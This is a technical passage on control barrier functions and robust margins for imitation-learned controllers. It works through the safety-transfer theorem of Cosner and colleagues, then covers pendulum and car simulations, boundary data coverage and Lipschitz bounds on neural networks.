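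The ordinary barrier condition, dh/dt ≥ −α(h), still holds after subtracting ε‖L_g h(x)‖ for the imitation error, so the learned controller keeps the original set forward invariant rather than an enlarged one.

This worst-case margin gives no guarantee for errors larger than the engineer planned for. In Kolathaya and Ames's example, the constant controller u = −1 provides a margin of 1·‖L_g h‖. This raises the tolerable error at x = 2 from 0.5 to 1.5, but an error of 2 again sends the state to infinity in 0.69 time units. The remainder (ε − 1)‖L_g h‖ has no upper bound because ‖L_g h‖ = x² grows without limit.

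Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, combine the two margins. If the expert's margin is φ₁‖L_g h‖ + φ₂‖L_g h‖², the same algebra shows that the learned controller keeps the system in the set

h(x) ≥ α⁻¹(−(max{0, ε − φ₁})²/(4φ₂)).

The protected set is the original set for errors up to φ₁ and grows gradually for larger errors. With α(h) = h, φ₁ = 0.1 and φ₂ = 1, an error of 0.1 causes no violation, and an error of 0.2 causes a violation of at most 0.0025. The engineer doesn't need to know ε to build this expert, only to calculate which set it protects. If the inputs are unlimited, every control barrier function admits such a margin, because the margin is zero wherever L_g h is zero, and a large enough input can meet it everywhere else.

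### The price of a margin

A larger φ brings the guaranteed set closer to the original but pushes the system away from where the engineer wanted it. In Alan and colleagues' two-dimensional example, h = x₁ − x₂ and the original controller gives dh/dt = −h + 1. They add a disturbance of 3 sin t to the input. Since L_g h = −1, the margin subtracts φ from the input. With α(h) = h, the guarantee allows a violation of up to 9/(4φ), which is 2.25 for φ = 1 and 0.225 for φ = 10. Their tuning constant is 1/φ.

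With the margin and the disturbance, the equation for h becomes

dh/dt = −h + 1 + φ − 3 sin t.

After an initial period, h oscillates around 1 + φ with an amplitude of about 2.1. Without a margin, it falls to −1.1 in each cycle, so the system repeatedly leaves the safe set. With φ = 1, its lowest value is about −0.1, a much smaller violation than the permitted 2.25. With φ = 10, h never falls below 8.9, so the system stays well inside the safe set, but its undisturbed resting point moves from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 11.

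Most of that displacement is unnecessary. The worst-case margin for this disturbance is 3, and the original controller already exceeds the barrier condition by 1. Subtracting 2 from the input would therefore protect the original set, with a resting point at x₁ = 3. The quadratic margin needs φ = 10 to make its guarantee tight because the guarantee must hold for every value of ‖L_g h‖, including small ones that never occur here.

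Alan and colleagues' own remedy is to let φ depend on h. Far inside the safe set an error is harmless, so the margin can be small there and grow toward the edge. They use

φ(h) = e^(−λh)/ε₀,

with positive constants λ and ε₀. The set's new edge lies where h* = α⁻¹(−ε²/(4φ(h*))), an equation with h* on both sides. Their theorem requires φ not to increase with h, which ensures that the system meets at least as large a margin the further it strays.

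The example uses ε₀ = e⁻² and λ = 2, so φ is 7.4 at the edge and 0.14 at h = 2. Solving for h* gives a possible violation of about 0.20, slightly less than with the constant φ = 10. But without a disturbance, the system rests at h ≈ 1.4 instead of 11.

They also tested the idea in 2021 in a detailed simulation of a heavy truck following another vehicle. The leading vehicle braked from 15 metres per second to a stop, at up to 8 metres per second squared. The disturbance came from everything the simple design model omitted, such as the response of the engine and brakes. Without a margin, the truck avoided a crash but left its safe set. A constant margin with φ = 0.4 was too small to prevent this. With φ = 0.67, the truck stayed in the safe set but kept a larger distance even at constant speed, which would probably invite other drivers to cut in. The varying margin kept the truck in the safe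 set without the extra distance.

In 2022 Alan and colleagues tested the method on a full-scale truck without a trailer, which they describe as the first experiment with control barrier functions on an automotive system. A controller that was safe in simulation became unsafe on the road because the real brakes did not deliver the commanded deceleration. The team measured the discrepancy, set the margin to account for it and repeated the test. The truck then braked early and hard enough to keep a safe distance. An engineer could use the same procedure for a learned controller by measuring imitation errors instead of brake errors, but measurements at some states do not bound the error at others.

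Nanayakkara and colleagues show in simulation that excessive margins can keep a robot from doing its task. A wheeled robot had to follow a weaving path that partly lay outside a permitted corridor, using a slightly wrong estimate of its state. The wrong estimate led to wrong actions, so it acted as an input error. The ordinary barrier condition failed for estimation errors as small as 0.1. A quadratic margin reduced the violations but did not eliminate them, while the combined margin kept the robot in the corridor for estimation errors up to a threshold. But with φ₁ = φ₂ = 2 and an estimation error of only 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and barely followed the path.

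They also found that very large margins make the controller's output change sharply with the state. In Kolathaya and Ames's example, the original expert is constant, but the repaired one has a slope of −4 at the edge. A network usually needs more data to approximate a steeper function equally well, so increasing the margin may also increase the imitation error it has to absorb.

### When the actuators cannot supply the margin

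Everything so far assumes that the expert can command any input. This is unrealistic for the varying margin in the truck simulation, whose constants, ε₀ = e⁻⁵ and λ = 0.5, give φ ≈ 148 at the edge of the safe set. When both vehicles travel at 15 metres per second, the formula would add about 230 metres per second squared of braking there, but the truck can manage only 6. The correction alone exceeds the brakes' capacity once h falls below about 7 metres. The simulated truck stayed safe in that one manoeuvre, but the theorem does not apply when the truck cannot deliver the commanded input.

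Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, derive the exact limit. Let U be the set of inputs that the actuators can deliver. At a state x, some input in U provides the quadratic margin if and only if

φ‖L_g h(x)‖² ≤ L_f h(x) + α(h(x)) + max over u in U of L_g h(x)u.

The right-hand side is the largest margin by which any available input can satisfy the barrier condition. If it is negative, no available input satisfies even the ordinary condition, so no choice of φ helps. Replacing the left-hand side by ε‖L_g h(x)‖ gives the corresponding test for the worst-case margin. If the only limit is ‖u‖ ≤ u_max, this test is the same as checking the ordinary barrier condition with the input limit reduced to u_max − ε.

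The car that drives toward a wall fails the test. Its barrier function, h = d − v²/(2a), assumes full braking at a. Full braking only just keeps h from falling, so the right-hand side is zero on the boundary, where h = 0. An expert with this barrier function has no margin for imitation error at any speed, and a learned controller that brakes even slightly too gently on the boundary hits the wall.

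The cure is to plan for weaker brakes:

h = d − v²/(2(a − ε)).

On the new edge, the worst-case margin requires braking at exactly a, which the car can deliver. A learned controller that falls short by ε still brakes at a − ε and stops in time. With a = 6 metres per second squared and ε = 1, this imitation error increases the stopping distance at 20 metres per second from 33 to 40 metres.

Li and colleagues repeat the two-dimensional example with the limit |u| ≤ 15. On the edge, at x₁ = x₂ = s, the largest possible φ is 15 − s. One of their test settings has φ ≈ 55 at the edge, and the resulting commands exceed the limit. Beyond s = 15 there is no safe input even without a margin, so an engineer would have to restrict the safe set before adding one. (Their paper calls the enlarged set "tightened", although it contains the original.)

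A varying margin that respects the limits everywhere can be chosen by checking the inequality at sample points and allowing for how much its terms can change between samples. A linear program then selects ε₀ and λ. In a simulated cruise-control task, acceleration was limited to between −6 and 0.8 metres per second squared. The resulting controller stayed within these limits, which the hand-tuned original exceeded, and kept a shorter following distance than three alternatives.

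However, the simulation does not establish the guarantee over the whole safe set. The method requires every state to lie within 0.1 of a sample, but 2,000 balls of that radius fill less than a thousandth of the sampled domain. The allowance for changes in h uses a slope of 0.2, which is too small because h changes by one metre for every metre of distance. The theorem's condition on the available inputs also covers only the original safe set, but the completing-the-square argument needs it to hold in the surrounding strip that a disturbed system may enter as well.

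Several constraints can conflict even if each leaves room for a margin. Suppose a system dx/dt = u must stay between −w and w. With α(h) = h, the two worst-case conditions are

−w − x + ε ≤ u ≤ w − x − ε.

An input satisfies both only if ε ≤ w. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact test of this kind for systems with one input. The actuator and the robust barrier conditions set lower and upper limits on the input, and the test subtracts the largest lower limit from the smallest upper one. If the result is negative, no input satisfies all the limits.

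Constraints that can be satisfied together now may become incompatible a moment later. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, construct a case with limited acceleration in which the quadratic program's command causes this. At the predicted next state, each of two constraints still has an admissible input, but no input satisfies both. Their controller predicts the shared margin one time step ahead for nine candidate commands. Among the candidates that reach a desired margin, it selects the one closest to the task's command. If none reaches it, the controller selects the candidate with the largest margin. In a demanding task, it intervened before the ordinary program became infeasible and completed the task. Predicting one step ahead does not by itself rule out infeasibility two steps ahead, so an expert of this kind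 would still need a proof that its margin persists before a learned controller could rely on it.

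## The theorem that transfers safety from expert to learned controller

The guarantees of input-to-state safety depend on ε, the largest imitation error at any state the system can reach, but only the errors at the data points are known from training. A theorem that Cosner and colleagues proved in 2022 needs only those errors, but it requires the expert to keep a larger margin and the learned controller's action not to change too steeply near the boundary of the safe set.

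### The expert program

At each state x, the expert controller solves the problem

minimize ‖v − k_nom(x)‖² over v, subject to

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)v ≥ −α(h(x)) + φ‖L_g h(x)‖² + a + b‖v‖.

Setting φ, a and b to zero gives the ordinary barrier-based quadratic program. The φ term is the quadratic margin of input-to-state safety and covers errors in the action. The a and b terms cover the distance between the current state and the nearest data point. The constant a covers the effect of changes in h and the drift over that distance.

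An action's effect on h also changes between a data point and the current state. Suppose L_g h is −0.50 at the data point and −0.48 at the current state. The action −1 then raises h at a rate of 0.50 at the data point and 0.48 at the current state, a loss of 0.02. For the action −10, the loss is 0.2. The margin b‖v‖ therefore grows with the size of the action.

The program was originally designed for a purpose other than imitation. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) used it to steer a four-legged robot around obstacles. Their φ covered the difference between the commanded velocity and the velocity the legs produced, while a and b covered errors in the measured obstacle positions. The same a and b work for imitation because a learned controller that does what the expert would do at a nearby data point behaves like an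 expert that has mistaken the current state for that data point.

Because of the term b‖v‖, the program is no longer a quadratic program. It is a second-order cone program, which is still convex and which standard solvers handle quickly. The new term also affects whether a solution exists. An action of size ‖v‖ in the best direction contributes ‖L_g h‖·‖v‖ to the left side and b‖v‖ to the right. If ‖L_g h‖ exceeds b and the inputs are unlimited, a large enough action always satisfies the constraint. Otherwise no action does better than v = 0, so a solution exists only if

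L_f h(x) + α(h(x)) ≥ φ‖L_g h(x)‖² + a.

On the boundary α(h) is zero. Wherever the input has little influence there, the drift alone must carry the state inward fast enough.

The 2021 experiments show that these margins can keep a robot from reaching its goal. In simulation, the robot had to walk between obstacles whose measured positions were off by 0.1 metres. Cosner and colleagues first used a = 0.065 and b = 0.485, which they derived from estimated Lipschitz constants. The robot stayed safe but made no progress toward its goal. A b of 0.485 requires almost half a unit of extra margin for every unit of commanded velocity, so the controller favors standing still. The team then had a user compare runs and label them safe or unsafe, while an algorithm proposed new constants. After 30 rounds the preferred values were a = 0.5 and b = 0.015, and the robot passed between the obstacles. Since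 b was then about thirty times smaller than the estimate, the formal guarantee no longer applied.

### Three conditions on the learned controller

Cosner and colleagues call a learned controller CBF-compliant (CBF stands for control barrier function) if it meets three conditions, with constants r₁, r₂, M and L:

1. Every state on the boundary of the safe set has a data point within a distance r₁.
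2. At every data point, the imitation error is at most M.
3. For any two states within r₂ of the boundary, the learned controller's actions differ by at most L times the distance between the states.

M bounds the largest error at any data point, whereas training minimizes the average error. L is the Lipschitz constant of the full map from state to action. If the controller uses camera images, L depends on how fast the image changes with the state and how fast the network's output changes with the image. Whether an engineer can meet and check these conditions is a separate problem from what the theorem proves.

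The conditions limit the learned controller's action at every state x within r₂ of the boundary. Some boundary state lies within r₂ of x, and some data point p lies within r₁ of that boundary state, so p is at most

r = r₁ + r₂

away from x. Between p and x, the learned controller's action changes by at most Lr. At p it differs from the expert's action by at most M. The action at x therefore differs from the expert's recorded action at p by at most

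E = Lr + M.

This step applies the third condition to the pair x and p, so p must also lie within r₂ of the boundary. In both of Cosner and colleagues' simulations, the data points are on the boundary itself.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, and for every δ ≥ 0 the states with −δ ≤ h(x) ≤ δ form a closed and bounded set. Suppose also that L_f h, L_g h, ‖L_g h‖² and α(h) have finite Lipschitz constants near the boundary. If φ, a and b are large enough, the learned controller makes the set

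h(x) ≥ α⁻¹(−E²/(2φ))

forward invariant. As in input-to-state safety, this set contains the original safe set and shrinks back to it as E goes to zero. Here, however, E comes from the sampling distance, the fit and the steepness of the learned controller.

The boundedness assumption rules out functions h that return toward zero far from the safe set. For example, h(x) = (1 − x²)/(1 + x⁴) describes the safe set from −1 to 1. The enlarged set h ≥ −0.001 extends this interval to about ±1.001, but it also contains every x beyond about ±31.6, so part of its boundary is far from the expert's data.

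### The proof

A trajectory can leave the enlarged set only by crossing its boundary, where h equals

h* = α⁻¹(−E²/(2φ)).

By Nagumo's condition, it is enough to show that h does not decrease there.

Increasing φ moves h* toward zero. Under the assumptions on h, a small change in the value of h moves the level surface only a little, so a large enough φ places the whole new boundary within r₂ of the old one. Every state x on the new boundary then has a data point p within distance r.

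Let k(p) be the expert's recorded action at p and k_θ(x) the learned controller's action at x. Under the learned controller,

dh/dt = [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)k(p)] + L_g h(x)(k_θ(x) − k(p)).

The bracket is the rate at which h would change if the system applied the expert's action from p at the state x. The expert's constraint holds at p, so

L_f h(p) + L_g h(p)k(p) ≥ −α(h(p)) + φ‖L_g h(p)‖² + a + b‖k(p)‖.

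The next step replaces the values at p by the values at x. Write Lip(q) for the Lipschitz constant of a function q near the boundary. Replacing q(p) by q(x) costs at most r·Lip(q). The constant a covers the replacements in the drift term, in α(h) and in the quadratic margin if

a ≥ r·[Lip(L_f h) + Lip(α(h)) + φ·Lip(‖L_g h‖²)].

Replacing L_g h(p) by L_g h(x) costs at most r·Lip(L_g h)·‖k(p)‖, which b‖k(p)‖ covers if

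b ≥ r·Lip(L_g h).

With a and b spent in this way, the bracket is at least −α(h(x)) + φ‖L_g h(x)‖².

The remaining term involves the difference between k_θ(x) and k(p), whose size is at most E. It can therefore lower dh/dt by at most E‖L_g h(x)‖, which leaves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)) + φ‖L_g h(x)‖² − E‖L_g h(x)‖.

Completing the square gives

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)) − E²/(4φ).

On the new boundary, −α(h*) equals E²/(2φ), so dh/dt is at least E²/(4φ). This bound is positive whenever E is positive, so the enlarged set is forward invariant.

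The calculation also shows that the published constant is looser than necessary. Cosner and colleagues bound the loss by E²/(2φ), but completing the square gives E²/(4φ). The set h(x) ≥ α⁻¹(−E²/(4φ)) is therefore forward invariant too, provided that the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary. Cosner's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty* (2025), repeats the imitation theorem with 1/(2φ) but uses 1/(4φ) in two related theorems about disturbances. The looser bound has the small advantage that the gradient needs no separate check, because dh/dt is strictly positive on the boundary of the corresponding set and so the gradient of h cannot be zero there.

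The proof compares the learned controller with the expert only at the data point p and never uses the expert's action at x. The expert program therefore needs a solution only at the data points, and the engineer does not need to know how steeply the expert's action changes between them.

An engineer who knows the Lipschitz constant L_k of the expert's action near the boundary could do without a and b. The imitation error at x is at most (L + L_k)r + M. Using this bound as ε in the ordinary input-to-state argument requires only the quadratic margin, as long as the expert meets its constraint throughout the strip around the boundary. The theorem's E is smaller because it omits L_k, but the theorem requires a and b.

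### A worked case

Take L = 4, r₁ = r₂ = 0.01, M = 0.05, φ = 2 and α(h) = h, and suppose that a and b are large enough. The learned controller's action then differs from the expert's action at the nearest data point by at most

E = 4 · 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.13.

The theorem guarantees h ≥ −0.13²/4 ≈ −0.0042, and the tighter constant gives h ≥ −0.0021. If h is 1 minus a quadratic function, the first bound widens the safe ellipse by about 0.2%, which raises an angle limit from 45 to 45.1 degrees.

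Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Change | E | Bound with 1/(2φ) | Bound with 1/(4φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | −0.0042 | −0.0021 |
| Perfect fit at the data points, M = 0 | 0.08 | −0.0016 | −0.0008 |
| Half the distance, r = 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.0020 | −0.0010 |
| Twice the steepness, L = 8 | 0.21 | −0.0110 | −0.0055 |
| Twice the margin, φ = 4 | 0.13 | −0.0021 | −0.0011 |

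Even a perfect fit at the data points leaves more than half of E, because the controller's action can still differ from the expert's between those points. Doubling φ halves the permitted violation but also raises the required a, because the formula for a includes φ.

These bounds hold only if the new boundary lies within r₂ = 0.01 of the old one. Let m be the smallest slope of h between the two boundaries. Moving in the direction of steepest ascent from h = −0.0042 to h = 0 takes a distance of at most 0.0042/m, so m ≥ 0.42 is enough.

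The same reasoning shows how large φ must be. With α(h) = h, the requirement is

(L(r₁ + r₂) + M)² ≤ 2φ·m·r₂.

The engineer can choose r₂. A narrow strip leaves little room for the new boundary, and a wide one increases E. The best compromise is r₂ = r₁ + M/L, which requires

φ ≥ 2L(Lr₁ + M)/m.

For L = 4, r₁ = 0.01, M = 0.05 and m = 1, this gives φ ≥ 0.72. Doubling M raises the requirement to 1.12, and doubling L raises it to 2.08, so in this case steepness in the learned controller increases the required φ more than inaccuracy does. Changing φ changes the expert, and hence the network that imitates it, so the engineer has to set targets for L and M before choosing φ, then check that the trained network meets them.

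### Why the errors do not accumulate

The guarantee does not weaken over time, because the bound on dh/dt at a state depends only on that state, the nearest data point and the two actions, not on how the system got there. Earlier errors may determine where the system approaches the boundary, but every part of the boundary has data nearby. By contrast, the bound for behavior cloning, T²ε, grows with the task length T.

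The data can cover the boundary even if the expert would never go there, because the engineer chooses the states at which to compute the expert's action. The proof concerns the finished controller, not how it was trained, so it also applies to a controller trained with DAgger or with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal the expert seems to pursue and then optimizes for it.

The position on a line, again with h = 1 − x and α(h) = h, makes this concrete. The boundary is the single state x = 1, so one data point there is enough and r₁ is zero. L_f h is zero and L_g h is always −1, so b can be zero and a only has to match r. With r₂ = 0.02, L = 4, M = 0.05 and φ = 0.5, E is again 0.13, and the expert obeys

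u ≤ 1 − x − 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 − x.

If its nominal controller always pushes to the right, the expert comes to rest at x = 0.48.

At x = 1, the expert commands −0.52, and the learned controller commands at most −0.47. Between x = 0.98 and x = 1.02, its command can rise by at most 0.08, to −0.39. Under the learned controller, x therefore always decreases in this strip and cannot leave the original safe set, although the theorem would allow x to reach about 1.017.

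### Freedom away from the boundary

In the same example, the conditions do not limit the learned controller's command at x = 0.5. If the command there were 3, toward the boundary, the system would move right, pass the expert's resting point and stop before x = 0.98. Its distance from the expert's trajectory would grow to as much as half a unit, but the system would remain safe.

A trajectory must reach the boundary before it can leave the safe set, so the controller only has to be regular enough in the interior for the equation of motion to have a unique solution. If the safe set is unbounded, as on the line, the controller must also not drive the state to infinity in finite time.

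A controller trained only on boundary states may be safe but useless, for instance if it stops in the middle of the safe set. Cosner and colleagues therefore add a corollary that assumes a data point within r₁ of every state in the safe set, not only those on the boundary. The safety guarantee stays the same because the safe set includes its boundary. They expect the extra data to make the learned controller behave more like the expert in the interior, but the corollary does not bound the distance between the two controllers' trajectories.

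### The pendulum simulation

In 2022, Cosner and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with camera images as input. For each system, they trained MobileNetV2, a compact image-recognition network with about 3.4 million parameters, with an extra layer that outputs the control action. Training minimized the squared imitation error plus a penalty on large parameters. The penalty tends to make a network less steep, but it does not set a value for L.

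The first system is an inverted pendulum with angle θ, torque τ and the equation of motion d²θ/dt² = sin θ + τ. The network received the angular velocity and an image of the pendulum 100 times per second. The nominal controller, τ = −0.75θ, counteracts part of gravity but does not keep the pendulum upright. The expert corrected this controller with φ = 2 and α(h) = h.

The choice of h helps ensure that the expert program has a solution. The torque has no immediate effect on h along a line through the center of the safe ellipse, and this line crosses the boundary at two states. Cosner and colleagues built h from a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the upright position that some torque can always reduce. Because the torque has no immediate effect on this measure at the two states, the drift alone reduces it there and moves the pendulum's state inward.

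The training data covered only the boundary of the ellipse, at a sampling distance of 0.01. The team set a and b by multiplying estimated Lipschitz constants on the boundary by 0.01, but the theorem requires multiplying by r₁ + r₂. If neighboring samples are 0.01 apart along the curve, every boundary state is within about 0.005 of a sample, which leaves 0.005 for r₂. The values of a and b may therefore have been adequate if the estimates also hold slightly off the boundary.

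Cosner and colleagues ran the learned controller for one second from each of a grid of states in the safe set. The smallest value of h in any run was 0.028, so the pendulum never left the safe set. They note on the web page for their code that the learned controller's trajectories still differed significantly from the expert's.

One second is short for this system. Under the nominal controller alone, a pendulum starting at rest from 20 degrees moves only to about 22 degrees in that time. Runs that start near the boundary with an outward velocity are more demanding, but even these started at h ≥ 0.028, since the minimum includes the starting states. All the training data had h = 0, so the simulation tested the network only at states it had not been trained on. The pendulum also never entered the strip outside the safe set where the theorem limits the violation.

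### The car simulation

The second system is a simplified car on an oval track with two straights. Its state is its position and heading, and its inputs are forward speed and turning rate. The network receives only the driver's view, 60 times per second. The nominal controller can drive around the track but leaves the safe set on the way.

Cosner and colleagues used one barrier function for the outer edge of the track and another for the inner edge. Each contains a position term and a smaller heading term that favors pointing toward the middle of the track. Without the heading term, a car driving parallel to an edge could not change h immediately, because driving forward would keep the distance to the edge constant and turning would change only the heading. L_g h would be zero, and since the car has no drift, the expert program would have no solution on the edge for any positive a.

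The expert enforced both constraints with φ = 0.5, a = 0.01, b = 0.0001 and α(h) = 10h. Consider a car on the outer edge of a straight, heading parallel to it. Each radian per second of inward turning raises h at a rate of 0.1, so the constraint requires

0.1ω ≥ 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.0001‖v‖,

where ω is the inward turning rate and v contains both inputs. The expert must turn inward at slightly more than 0.15 radians per second. At this state, the learned controller can turn too slowly by that amount before h starts to fall.

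The training data covered the boundary at a sampling distance of 0.1. Each run lasted three seconds, and the starting positions covered the interior of the track, all with the same heading. The smaller of the two barrier functions never fell below 0.030. In a separate 15-second comparison from one starting state, the nominal controller left the safe set, while the expert and the learned controller stayed inside.

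Cosner and colleagues acknowledge that their constants for the car are probably much smaller than the theorem requires. They found the Lipschitz constants hard to estimate and expected the resulting controller to be too cautious. The formula for h gives a rough estimate of the shortfall. Suppose the straight's outer edge is one unit from the track's long axis. Near this edge, h changes by about 2 per unit of distance, so α(h) changes by about 20 per unit. Over a distance of 0.1, that alone requires a ≥ 2, compared with the 0.01 used in the simulation.

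The shortfall in b is even larger. The simulation used 0.0001, but the proof requires b ≥ 0.2 because the effect of forward speed on h changes by about 2 per radian as the car's heading turns away from parallel to the edge. With b = 0.2, the expert program would have no solution when the car drives parallel to the edge, because each unit of turning would add 0.1 to the left side of the constraint and 0.2 to the right. On a track of this size, the theorem's constants would leave the expert a solution there only if r₁ + r₂ were below 0.05.

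The theorem also assumes a single smooth h, but the car's safe set uses the minimum of two functions, which generally has a kink where they are equal. This kink is a minor problem because it lies between the edges and the proof could treat each edge separately. The heading term causes another kink where the straights meet the curves, and this one reaches the boundary. L_g h jumps there, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

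In both simulations, the system held each action constant until the next image arrived, while the theorem assumes that the action follows the state continuously. The margin can also cover this difference. If the state moves at most s between updates, and the bound L also holds over that distance, holding the action adds at most Ls to E. In the worked case, the state moves at one unit per second and the action updates 100 times per second, so s = 0.01. E rises from 0.13 to 0.17, and the guaranteed bound falls from −0.0042 to −0.0072. For their walking robot, Cosner and colleagues also included the effect of periodic updates in the disturbance that φ covers. The imitation simulations assumed no delay between taking an image and applying the action, although a real camera and network would add one.

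Neither simulation isolates the effect of the robust margin, because Cosner and colleagues compared the learned controller with the robust expert and the nominal controller, but not with a network trained on an expert without φ, a and b. Such a network might also have stayed in the safe set in runs this short.

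## Bounding the imitation error on every boundary state

To apply the theorem of Cosner and colleagues, an engineer needs three numbers: the largest imitation error M at the data points, a distance r₁ such that every boundary state lies within r₁ of a data point, and the learned controller's Lipschitz constant L near the boundary. M is the easiest to obtain.

### From average error to maximum error

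Training minimizes the average error, which can be small even when the error at a single state is large. With N data points and a mean squared error of q, the error at one point can be as large as √(Nq). To guarantee M = 0.05 at 10,000 data points from the average alone, the engineer would have to reduce q to 0.00000025.

Because the data set is finite, a short program can compare the expert's action with the learned controller's at every data point and return the largest difference, so the engineer doesn't need to rely on the average. If the largest difference is too big, the engineer can continue training with more weight on the worst states.

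The error is harder to bound between data points. If it changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, an error of 1 at some state implies errors of at least 0.5 everywhere within a distance of 0.05. On a boundary curve of length 5, those states make up 2% of the curve and raise the mean squared error over evenly spaced samples to at least 0.005, which the engineer would notice. On an 11-dimensional boundary of unit size, the states within that distance make up about 10⁻¹⁴ of the boundary, so a data set of any practical size would probably include none of them.

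### Covering the boundary

A boundary has one dimension fewer than the state space. The pendulum's state has two components, so its boundary is a curve, and a few hundred points cover it at a spacing of 0.01. A flying robot's state, made up of its position, orientation and their rates of change, has 12 components, so its boundary has 11 dimensions. If this boundary measures one unit in each direction, a grid with spacing 0.1 has 10¹¹ points. An expert program that runs 1,000 times per second would need more than three years to label them.

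Even that grid does not give r₁ = 0.1, because the center of a grid cell lies 0.05·√11 ≈ 0.17 from the nearest point. Reducing this distance to 0.1 takes about 3 × 10¹³ points, and each further halving of r₁ multiplies the number of points by 2¹¹ = 2,048.

If the learned controller uses a camera, each data point also needs an image. A simulator can render one for any state. On a real machine, someone would have to bring the car or robot to the edge of its safe set, at the right speed, and take a picture there.

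Some problems need far fewer data points because of their structure. On the ring-shaped track, the radial speed and the barrier function don't depend on the angle. If the radial part of the learned controller doesn't take the angle as input either, two data points, at r = 1 and r = 2, cover the entire boundary. This doesn't work for a controller that uses a camera, because the image changes as the car moves around the track.

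Another way to save data is to skip the parts of the boundary that the system never approaches. But the engineer then has to prove that the system never reaches those parts under the learned controller, which is close to the original problem. In practice, engineers settle for collecting more data near unsafe states, without proving they have covered everything.

### Pushing demonstrations toward danger

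A careful expert seldom comes near the boundary, so its ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of moving away from it. DART (2017) fits the noise to the learned controller's errors, which widens the range of states in the data without targeting dangerous ones. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) deliberately targets dangerous states.

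At each state of a demonstration, the program by Qiu and colleagues looks for the command that would keep the robot furthest from any collision, then disturbs the robot in the opposite direction. The underlying problem is a game between a controller that steers away from collisions and a disturbance that pushes toward them. For control-affine systems, they reduce this game to an ordinary optimization. If commands can reach size ū and the disturbance can reach size d̄, the controller can cancel the disturbance and still have ū − d̄ left for steering. The program samples 500 or 1,000 random command sequences within this smaller limit, simulates each one several steps ahead, and combines those that stay furthest from obstacles.

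The robot executes the expert's action plus the disturbance, while the data set records only the expert's action. At every step, the program draws the disturbance's size at random between zero and a chosen maximum. The recorded actions therefore include recoveries from dangerous situations of varying severity.

In a simulated task, a four-legged robot used a laser scanner to walk past obstacles. Adding Gaussian or uniform noise to the demonstrations did not make the learned controller safer. DART helped somewhat, and the targeted disturbance helped most. The collision rate was 37% when the targeted disturbance was capped at 30% of the largest command, 34% at 50%, and 19% at 70%. Qiu and colleagues warn that a stronger disturbance would push the robot into states it cannot recover from, which would spoil the demonstrations.

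On a simulated race track, DAgger did worse than plain behavior cloning. The expert was a simple path follower, which gave erratic and overly aggressive commands once the car had strayed from its path. More data near the boundary therefore help only if the expert acts well there, as a barrier-based program does wherever it has a solution. On a track not in the training data, the car averaged 68 metres with targeted disturbances, 49 with Gaussian noise and 26 with plain behavior cloning.

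The team also tested a small quadrotor with eight distance sensors flying past obstacles. In simulation, the controller trained with disturbances was safe from 73 of 100 starting positions, compared with 41 for ordinary cloning. In real flights, it succeeded in 9 of 12 attempts, compared with 3 of 12. If the two controllers were equally good, a gap as large as the one in real flights would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

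These experiments support collecting data near dangerous states, but they don't establish the theorem's conditions. A controller that fails in a quarter of its flights has no safety guarantee, and the method doesn't measure r₁ or M. The method also visits only the dangerous states that its own disturbances lead to.

### How steep is the network?

The third number, L, limits how much the learned controller's action can change between data points. Sampling cannot establish L, because comparing the actions at many pairs of nearby states gives only the steepest slope among those pairs, and a steeper one may lie between the samples.

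Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function to every component. The matrix lengthens a vector by at most a factor of ‖W‖, its largest singular value. Common activation functions, such as max(0, z) and tanh, have slopes of at most 1. The product of the factors ‖W‖ over all layers is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and it is the standard one.

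This product is often far too large. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate by 10 and shrinks the second by 10, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the slope is 1, but the product of their norms is 100. Activation functions can also make the bound too large. The network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) computes |x|, which has slope 1, but the product bound gives 2 because it treats both units as active at once. If each of 50 layers inflates the bound by 50%, the final bound is more than 600 million times too large.

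Bounds are tighter on small regions, because the slopes of many units can change only a little there. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) start by bounding the input to every unit over a region, which limits the slope of each activation function there. Their program then multiplies the derivatives one layer at a time, replacing each product of uncertain quantities with linear upper and lower bounds. If the result is too loose to be conclusive, the program splits the region along its longest edge and tries again.

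They used these bounds to verify neural-network barrier functions, but a bound on a controller's gradient over a region is also a Lipschitz constant there. Their program verified a network with two hidden layers of 64 units in 1.7 seconds, whereas an exact logic solver took 635 seconds. It verified a network with three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds. Another benchmark, also with two layers of 64 units, took 36 minutes and used about three million regions. The image-recognition network in Cosner and colleagues' simulations has roughly fifty times as many parameters as the largest of these networks.

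The program had to split most finely where the barrier condition held only narrowly or h was close to zero, so a larger robust margin would also make verification faster.

With a camera, L applies to the whole map from state to image to action. Suppose the image contains a vertical edge between black and white, 100 pixels tall, and moving the car by 0.01 units shifts this edge by one pixel. Then 100 pixel values change by 1 each, so the distance between the two images is √100 = 10, which is a rate of 1,000 per unit of movement. To guarantee L = 4 by multiplying this rate by the network's own rate of change, the engineer would need a network whose output changes by at most 0.004 per unit of change in the image.

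The true L may be much smaller than the product, because a network can learn to ignore most changes in the image. But proving this requires a mathematical description of how the image depends on the state, and that dependence may not be continuous. If a simulator colors each pixel according to the object at the pixel's center, the pixel's value jumps when an object's edge crosses that center, so the camera map has no finite Lipschitz constant. Blending colors at the edges removes these jumps.

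### Proving invariance face by face

An engineer can do without M, r₁ and L by proving directly that the learned controller keeps the state from crossing the boundary. Such a proof covers whole regions of the boundary instead of individual points.

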